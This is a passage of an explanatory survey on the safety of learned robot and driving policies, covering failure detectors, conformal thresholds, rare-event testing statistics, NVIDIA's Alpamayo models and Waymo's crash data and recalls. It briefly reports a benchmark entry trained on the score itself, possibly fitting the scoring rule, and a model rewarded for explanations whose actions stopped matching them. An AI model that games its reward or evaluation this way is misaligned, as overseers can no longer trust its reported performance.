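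On a real robot that had to screw a leg into a table, success rose from 44% with cloning to 92% with DARP, over 50 attempts each. On six simulated manipulation tasks, the gains were 15 to 31 points. Pfeifer and colleagues also let a cloned policy drift towards failure and handed control to DARP at different moments. DARP could still score well only if it took over by about halfway through a block-stacking run, or by about 80% of the way through a run with a hopping robot.

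DARP depends on finding relevant neighbours, and it did worse than behaviour cloning when it had too few of them or little or no information about the preceding states. Averaging is also risky when the neighbours pass an obstacle on different sides. For Push-T, Pfeifer and colleagues replaced the average with a mixture distribution, and this version scored 70, against 48 for cloning. In a maze where nearby positions on opposite sides of a wall required opposite actions, DARP still succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 25% for cloning.

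A related approach makes new observations look more like those in the training data. *PALM* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) crops the camera image around the gripper and removes the gripper's horizontal position from the policy's inputs. In simulation, moving the objects, turning the camera or changing the robot reduced its success rate by a relative 8% on average, compared with 71% for plain cloning. On a real robot the drop was 24%. The crop hides everything far from the gripper, so a separate program has to bring the arm close to the object first, and the policy can't react to a person approaching from the side.

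### Scores for unfamiliar states

Kelly and colleagues also used their driving policy to detect risk. They trained it as an ensemble of several networks and measured "doubt", the disagreement among the networks' outputs. They set a risk threshold at the average doubt when the person took over, counting only the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in states below the threshold had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures for cars that started above it. However, doubt stays low when the networks agree on a wrong action.

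Other detectors learn what successful runs look like, so they need no examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect and too varied to cover. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several ways for such detectors to score observations. The best one uses a flow model that turns familiar observations into Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce an improbable noise value, which gives it a high score.

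An unfamiliar state doesn't always lead to failure. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to wipe up spills using only white and grey towels, and it sometimes succeeded with a green one. A detector that raises an alarm at every new colour would raise too many false alarms to be useful. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a system that first flags anomalies and then uses a vision-language model to discard the harmless ones.

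In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, they train one network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on successful runs. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations. To measure uncertainty, they sample many action chunks, sort the actions into bins and calculate the entropy, which is high when the samples spread over many bins. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, they fill only two bins and the entropy is 0.69, even though the actions are far apart. An even spread over ten bins gives 2.30.

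Across five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than previous detectors. But because it requires both signals to be high, it will miss a policy that consistently chooses the same wrong action in an unfamiliar scene. Goal misgeneralisation is even harder to detect. When OpenVLA-OFT picked up the alphabet soup instead of the tomato sauce, the scene was familiar and the movement was well practised, so both signals could have been low.

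### Deriving a conformal threshold

A score is useful only with a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from a small number of successful runs, without any assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. Suppose a robot completes nine successful runs and the highest anomaly scores in them, in order, are

2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.5, 3.9, 4.6

If a tenth successful run under the same conditions is exchangeable with the first nine, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any rank from lowest to highest. The chance that it has the highest score is therefore one in ten, so a threshold of 4.6 gives a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs.

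In general, for n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With nine runs and δ at 20%, k is 8 and the threshold is 3.9. A δ of 5% requires at least 19 runs, and 1% requires at least 99. Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues let the threshold change during the task because normal scores change too, for instance when the gripper touches an object. They use some of the calibration runs to find the average score at each moment and the rest to decide how far above that average a successful run's score may rise.

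The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the false-alarm rate from a particular set can exceed the guaranteed rate. With nine runs and the threshold at the highest score, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 20%.

It also covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores regardless of what the robot did would satisfy it, but would catch only about 10% of failures. The same limit applies to the detector for surgical robots in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), which also sets its threshold from successful runs. Developers have to test a detector on failures to find out how many it misses.

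Even the limit on false alarms is no longer guaranteed under distribution shift, because runs under new conditions are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Suppose new lighting adds 2 to every score without affecting the robot's work. Six of the nine successful runs above would then exceed 4.6, so the false-alarm rate would be about two in three instead of one in ten. A shift can also lower the scores. If a dirty lens blurs every image into a similar grey, the scores might be low while the robot fails. The developer can recalibrate with successful runs under the new conditions, but only if they know about the change in advance, and the detector is most needed for unexpected changes.

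### What to do after an alarm

Many alarms will be false if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, and its detector catches every failure but also raises an alarm in 10% of the successful runs. The detector then raises 98 false alarms and 20 real ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. If stopping always prevents the failure, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile on average only when a failure would do at least about six times as much harm as a stop.

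Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm folding shirts and only delays the work a little. The robot can hold still until a person corrects it, and the correction can become new training data. But a surgical robot holding tissue, or a kitchen robot tilting a pan of hot oil, may do harm if it stops.

Stopping is also dangerous for a car on a motorway. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking gently at 3 metres per second squared takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. It then stands in a lane where other drivers expect moving traffic. Braking harder shortens the distance but gives the driver behind less time to react. A car that stops on a level crossing or in the middle of a junction may be in more danger than one that continues slowly for a few seconds.

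Asking a person for help may take too long when the car is moving. If someone needs five seconds to understand the scene and take the wheel, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. The drivers in Kelly and colleagues' experiment were already watching the road. Remote assistance, which robotaxi companies use, suits a car that has already reached a safe place better than one that is about to crash.

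Kelly and colleagues suggested, as future work, that a more conservative controller could take over when a policy's doubt is high. In a car, such a controller might keep to the lane, slow down gradually and pull onto the hard shoulder. The alarm has to come early enough, just as DARP could rescue a failing run only up to a certain point. Two thresholds, as in LazyDAgger, would stop control from switching back and forth. The fallback controller also needs information unaffected by whatever caused the alarm. If fog blocks the cameras' view, a simpler program that uses the same cameras to find the hard shoulder is no safer, so the car needs radar, a stored map or a path it planned before the view disappeared.

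## Statistics of rare events and the search for edge cases

Average performance is a poor measure of how often rare failures happen. Suppose a driving policy's planned positions are 30 centimetres from the human driver's on average, but once in 100,000 images it plans a path five metres from the right one, through a pedestrian. That mistake adds only 0.05 millimetres to the average error. A developer who compared policies by average error would therefore choose a policy that was a millimetre better on ordinary roads but still hit the pedestrian over one that avoided the pedestrian.

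Counting failures avoids this problem, but a test may be too short to contain any.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot completes n runs without failing, and each run has the same independent chance p of failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, since a higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms gives

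n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n independent runs without a failure is about 3/n. The limit is about 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in n runs raises it to about 4.7/n.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to fatal crashes. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If each mile is a trial, driverless cars would need to cover 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 3,000 would take five months,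 so a large commercial service could feasibly drive that far, but a small test fleet could not.

Even a safe car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed for tests that allow failures. To estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester needs to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. The table gives the miles needed for each kind of event.

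| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no events during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

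In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Evidence about crashes and injuries arrives much sooner than evidence about deaths, but using it to predict deaths requires assuming that all three rates fall together.

The figure of 275 million miles also depends on several assumptions. Every mile must carry the same independent risk, but one icy night can cause many crashes and one crash can kill several people. The software must stay the same, because an update can introduce a new fault. The test roads must resemble those the car will use, so a clean record on dry city streets puts no upper bound on the death rate on snowy motorways. Kalra and Paddock also assume the human death rate is constant and exactly known, though they point out that it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Their rate includes motorcyclists, who die far more often per mile, and leaving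 them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test.

### Long tails and the Good–Turing estimate

A distribution has a long tail when it contains many kinds of event that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of road hazard, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million kilometres on average. It then meets a hazard about every 1,000 kilometres. After a million kilometres it has met about 1,000 hazards of roughly 950 kinds, and it has not yet met the other 9,000 or so. A developer who fixed every problem the car had met would have dealt with less than a tenth of the 10,000 kinds.

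In practice, nobody knows how many kinds of hazard exist. The statistician I. J. Good published a way round this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a log contains N events, and N₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

The estimate works because the next event on the road should be new about as often as an event picked at random from the log is new compared with the rest of the log. That happens with probability N₁/N, since N₁ of the N events are the only ones of their kind in the log. In the example above, about 905 kinds would have appeared exactly once among the 1,000 hazards, giving an estimate of 90%, which matches the true share of hazards still unseen.

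Real hazards vary in frequency. Suppose a fleet logs 2,000 unusual events, mostly familiar ones such as roadworks, and 120 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next event is a new kind is about 120/2,000, or 6%. If each car meets an unusual event every 1,000 kilometres, it meets a new kind about every 17,000 kilometres. A fleet that drives 200,000 kilometres a day would initially meet about 12 new kinds daily.

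The estimate depends on how the developer sorts events into kinds. If a deer at night counts as a different kind from a deer by day, more kinds appear only once and the estimate rises. The estimate also assumes that future events resemble those in the log, so it can't account for a new type of electric scooter. An unseen kind of event may also be harmless, or the policy may handle it well.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is that dangerous situations are rare and involve a huge number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of other people, rather than the shape of the distribution. They are right that a rare hazard is hard to learn from whether or not it belongs to a long tail. But the shape matters to a developer deciding what to do next. If one known hazard caused most crashes, the developer could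 stage it repeatedly, as Amin and colleagues did with the badly folded T-shirt. With thousands of different hazards, staging each one repeatedly would be impractical.

### The curse of rarity

During training, the algorithm updates the policy's parameters by averaging over a batch of examples. If one image in a million shows a particular hazard, a batch of 1,000 images contains no example of it 99.9% of the time. When an example does appear, the 999 ordinary images can outweigh it. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. The problem gets worse as a car becomes safer, because it produces fewer failures to learn from.

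They prove a lower bound on how much noise the ordinary examples add to training. Suppose the ordinary examples push the parameters in random directions that cancel out on average, and the typical size of a push is the same for ordinary and critical examples. If critical examples make up a fraction f of the data, ignoring the ordinary ones leaves the average parameter change the same and divides the variance of that change by at least 1/f. With one critical example in 1,000, a developer who kept all the data would need batches at least 1,000 times larger to estimate the average change equally precisely.

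The theorem suits training simulated drivers to cause crashes, where uneventful driving contains almost no useful information. It applies less well to the driving policy itself, which also has to learn ordinary driving. A policy trained only on emergencies might brake hard at harmless shadows. Liu and Feng say that their conditions need not hold exactly, but the 1/f figure depends on them.

Showing rare examples more often during training is a common remedy. According to Liu and Feng, such methods usually handle imbalances below 1,000 to one, but imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one. They suggest three broader approaches: collect or generate more rare events, build models that can reason about situations that barely appear in their training data, and prevent dangerous situations from arising, for example with cautious driving rules or roadside sensors.

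### Importance sampling

A simulator can make rare events common and then correct for having done so. This method, importance sampling, is the basis of much accelerated testing. Let x stand for everything that varies in a simulated trip, including what other drivers do. In normal traffic, x has probability P(x). The tester instead draws n trips from a more dangerous distribution, q(x), and estimates the crash rate as

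(1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The weight P/q reduces the contribution of each crash in proportion to how much more common the tester made that trip.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000, and the policy crashes in 10% of those cases. Its true crash rate is one in a million trips. If the tester makes the other car cut in on half of all simulated trips, each trip with a cut-in has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. A test of 1,000 trips produces about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 53 million trips for the same precision.

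The method can fail badly if the tester misses a cause of crashes. Suppose the policy also misreads a traffic light and crashes once in a million ordinary trips. The true crash rate is then two in a million, but the 1,000-trip test will almost certainly contain no such crash and will still give an estimate of about one in a million. If the test did contain one, that crash would have a weight of about 2 and the estimate would jump to 0.2%, roughly a thousand times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many repeated tests, but nearly every individual test gives about half the true rate.

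Long trips in heavy traffic are also difficult, because the weight of a trip is the product of the weights for every altered decision by every other driver. If a test changes the odds of 100 decisions by 10% each, the weights of trips can vary by a factor of about 14,000, and a few trips may determine the whole estimate.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a trip, falls below a threshold, rather than how often the vehicle crashes. This avoids having to define correct driving in every case, which is hard because even running a red light may be right, for example to escape an out-of-control lorry approaching from behind.

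### Training traffic to test a car

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to choose the dangerous distribution. Their simulated drivers mostly behave like those in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. The reward depends on the variance of the crash estimate, so the drivers learn to make the estimate precise rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

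Feng and colleagues addressed the curse of rarity by training only on the moments when a crash was a realistic possibility. In a preliminary task, where the simulated drivers just had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Training then succeeded, while ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

One study tested a driving program over 400-metre stretches of a simulated two-lane motorway. The program crashed in about 0.16 of every million runs in normal traffic, and in 3,210 of every million when the surrounding vehicles were trained to create dangerous situations. After weighting to correct for the added danger, the results agreed with the normal crash rate. Estimating that rate to a set level of precision took 190 million runs in normal traffic and 91,000 with the trained vehicles, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100.

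Crashes had become about 20,000 times more frequent, so the speed-up was only a tenth of the increase in crash frequency. Judging by these figures, the normal test needed about 30 crashes and the accelerated one about 290. The accelerated test needs more because its crashes have unequal weights, so each provides less information on average.

Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real self-driving car among virtual traffic on a motorway track and an urban track, so they could observe the car's physical response without putting other vehicles at risk. The training method mattered, since a version that gathered data with the policy it was still learning underestimated the crash rate.

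### What a simulator leaves out

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match the average result in their own model of normal traffic. If that model leaves out a hazard, so does the accelerated test. Suppose 30% of a car's real crashes come from causes that the simulator doesn't contain, such as a mattress on the road or glare on a wet camera lens. The simulated crash rate will settle at 70% of the true rate, and running the test a thousand times longer will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

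The recordings used to build simulators can also lack rare events. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) observe that the available driving data often contain only typical behaviour. They generate rare situations and estimate their probabilities using a theory of bounded rationality, in which people make reasonable decisions with limited information and attention. Tests can then include situations missing from the recordings, but their accuracy depends on the theory.

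Generative models can now produce rare scenes, such as a mattress on a motorway, in realistic detail. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced OmniDreams, a generative model for simulating unusual driving scenes at scale. A generated scene can reveal a failure, as the adversary's games against KataGo did in Go. To turn failures into a crash rate, the developer still needs P(x), the frequency of each scene on real roads, which can't be determined from how realistic the scene looks.

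### Waymo's long-tail dataset

Another way to find edge cases is to search a large fleet's recordings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) released 4,021 clips of unusual situations, such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and workers directing traffic, recorded by cars from the robotaxi company Waymo. To measure how rare such situations are, the researchers applied their search to 6.4 million miles of driving. Hand-written rules and a language model selected 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total.

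That is about one mile in 3,100. In 2013, US drivers covered about 92 million miles for each road death. The dataset therefore tests uncommon situations, most of which are much more frequent than fatal crashes. The search relied heavily on automatic labels for objects, lanes and movements, so it may have missed hazards that the labelling software failed to recognise.

There are often several good responses to an unusual event, so Xu and colleagues do not simply compare a policy with the recorded driver. At a critical moment in each clip, human raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A policy's planned path earns the rating of a path that it matches closely. At normal road speeds, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Outside these limits, the score is

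rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit. A path 1.5 metres to the side of one rated 10 scores 3.2 at three seconds. The final score averages the best matches at three and five seconds, and cannot fall below 4.

A basic model scored 7.14 on an internal test set. Its score rose to 7.22 with training on the new clips, to 7.30 with more cameras, and to 7.39 with a choice among several sampled paths. Poutine, the best of the entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, scored 7.986 on the public test set. Its developers had used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so part of its lead may come from fitting the raters' preferences and the scoring rule.

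These averages can hide serious failures. A policy could average 8 by choosing perfect paths in two-thirds of the clips and scoring the minimum of 4 in the rest. It would score 4 for turning right when every rated path turns left. The policy also never drives during the test, so the test cannot reveal compounding errors.

### NVIDIA's reasoning models

NVIDIA pursues Liu and Feng's second approach, better reasoning, with its Alpamayo models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path, for instance that it should move right to avoid construction barriers. NVIDIA fine-tuned the model on 700,000 video clips labelled with such explanations.

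On difficult recorded scenes, the average error of the best of six predicted paths fell from 0.994 metres without explanations to 0.868 metres with them, an improvement of about 12%. On more ordinary scenes the improvement was about 5%, so explanations helped more where driving was harder. However, the error on the difficult scenes was 0.928 metres for a model trained to name its manoeuvre, such as slowing down or turning, but not to explain it, so about half of the gain may come from choosing a manoeuvre explicitly. The best-of-six measure also does not penalise a model for five bad paths, although a car has to follow just one.

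NVIDIA then let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% (±3) to 11% (±2). The share with a close encounter fell from 4% (±3) to 3% (±2), a difference of about one scene. An 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 4% to 3% would require roughly 5,300 independent scenes per model. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car. The results also exclude incidents in which the car had moved more than four metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there, so they may omit some of the worst mistakes.

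When NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward a driving model only for the quality of its explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the model's planned actions matched them less often and its path error rose slightly. Adding a reward for acting consistently with the explanation corrected both problems. With a further reward for safety, close encounters fell to 3.7%, from 6.9% before reinforcement learning.

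NVIDIA released the latest version, *Alpamayo 2 Super*, in August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters, about three times as many as earlier models in the series, and can use cameras on every side of the car. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, NVIDIA measured a path error of 0.911 metres, compared with 0.916 for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. In 913 simulated scenes, the larger model scored 1.50 (±0.13) and the smaller one 1.37 (±0.10), where higher is better. The difference in path error is tiny, and the margins of error for the simulation scores overlap.

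NVIDIA also released AlpaGym, which trains driving policies in simulation on the consequences of their own actions. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, AlpaGym's simulated traffic can react to the car, unlike the recorded traffic in the 2025 test. This should expose compounding errors that recorded scenes miss, but the policy will still practise only on events that the simulator can produce.

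On a separate test of reasoning about driving scenes, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, compared with 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super and 0.414 for its smaller predecessor. Broad training may therefore help a model interpret unusual scenes, but the reinforcement-learning results give reason to doubt that good interpretation is evidence of good driving.

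## Driverless cars in public service

Robotaxis are the largest public trial of learned driving. The leading US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Engineers combine the learned networks in a robotaxi with maps, hand-written rules, safety checks and staff who can advise the car remotely, so a failure can come from any part of the system or from the way two parts interact.

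### Waymo's and Tesla's designs

Waymo described its current design in December 2025. One large network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses). A vision-language model based on Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning car ahead. Another network uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths, and a separate layer of software checks these paths. When the software can't resolve a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant gives information or advice, and the car continues to drive itself.

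Tesla relies on cameras alone. In 2024 it replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network that turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration. Customers use this software, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in their own cars, where the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla can therefore draw on billions of miles of driving on many kinds of road, far more than Waymo can. Its design is also closer than Waymo's to a single learned policy, so it has fewer separate parts that could catch a mistake, but also fewer that could conflict.

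### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below were calculated from its published percentages and differences, and the confidence intervals were calculated from those counts, assuming the human crash rate is known exactly.

| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
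|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It includes crashes regardless of fault.

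NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate it uses for human drivers to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, but Waymo's 183 would still be 74% lower.

The serious-injury figure is less certain because it depends on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

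Empty cars could also make the injury figures look better, because they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

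The reduction varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but a robotaxi can do little about a driver who fails to stop behind it.

Waymo's own researchers carry out this analysis, but they have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and release the crash and mileage data so others can check the results. Even so, the company chose the benchmark, which does not adjust for the time of day and includes drunk drivers and old cars. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models, so newer cars alone do not explain its advantage. Quartz (2026) reports another criticism from analysts, that the cars travel only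 on urban roads mapped in advance.

These problems could change the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain an 82% reduction. The data are strong evidence that Waymo's system has fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the city streets where it operates. The data do not cover freeways, or snow, which is rare in all five cities in the comparison.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not yet driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths. At the 2013 US death rate, human driving over this distance would result in about three deaths on average, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they are indirect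 evidence from the company's own simulator.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove past while children could still be crossing.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With these predictions, the system sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus it had stopped for, and moved the car out of the way.

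A rule that had caused no such problem with the old predictions failed with the new ones. The new predictions were in effect a distribution shift for the rule, although nothing on the road had changed. This was not a failure to recognise something rare, since school buses are common and the cars had often responded correctly at first.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)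 reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes another violation, in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

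The car had stopped correctly, but the human assistant gave it a wrong answer. The November update had corrected a conflict between a rule and a prediction, but it could not prevent an assistant's mistake.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA states in *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The fix therefore did not end the violations, but this does not necessarily mean they became more frequent, because the faulty software had been in wide use for about two months before that date, while the period after it was much longer and Waymo's fleet was growing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

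### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a junction where every driver must stop and take turns. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service.

Waymo traced the delays to its remote assistance. Its cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed at a dark traffic light. During the power cut, many cars sent requests at once, and staff could not answer them quickly enough. A fallback that works for isolated failures can therefore break down when one cause affects the whole fleet.

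Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests for help. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from more crossings, and only another large power cut can test the change properly.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on.

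Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim fix used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. These restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flood, but do not change how it responds to one. If no later incidents occurred, that would therefore be evidence that the restrictions work, not that the software now handles floods. Waymo was still developing a final fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

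### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then allowed it again after improving how its operations responded to planned closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction.

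In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down if the car might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

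California then barred Waymo from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the state also cited a car that tried to pass a police vehicle that was slowing traffic, and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall, this time for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

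Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents but was still working on a fix in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed an update for that problem on 6 November.

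The May incidents also show why failures in a robotaxi fleet are not independent. If one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may still read them correctly, but seven cars with the same software can all make the same mistake in one day. In an estimate of how often such layouts occur, the seven errors may count as little more than one observation, but each put a vehicle among road workers.

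### More miles and more glitches

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (August 2026) links new failures to Waymo's spread to 15 US cities, where its cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared to handle. A fleet that drives twice as far will have about twice as many failures even if its software is no worse, so the number of failures cannot show whether the cars are driving worse.

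Waymo had driven 127 million fully autonomous miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). It drove more than that in the following nine months.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers seems to have held steady as its mileage grew. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles, and the figure was still 82% at 271 million. Allowing for rounding, the reduction over the last 100 million miles or so must have been between about 80% and 84%, if Waymo calculated both totals in the same way.

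No similar rate can be calculated for the other failures. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in April and May and at least 11 times in October and November, but a rate would require the number of freeway miles driven or construction zones passed in each period. The problem persisted, but without those figures it is unclear whether it became more or less common.

Crash rates also leave out some harms, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency services and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Robotaxis can have a low crash rate and still interfere with emergency services, so a city has to consider the two separately.

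### New cities as a test of distribution shift

When Waymo enters a new city, its cars encounter unfamiliar junctions, road markings and driving habits. If the software had mainly learned the details of Phoenix and San Francisco, the cars should crash more often in other cities. The table gives injury crashes per million miles in the five cities with enough data.

| City | Million driverless miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
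|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
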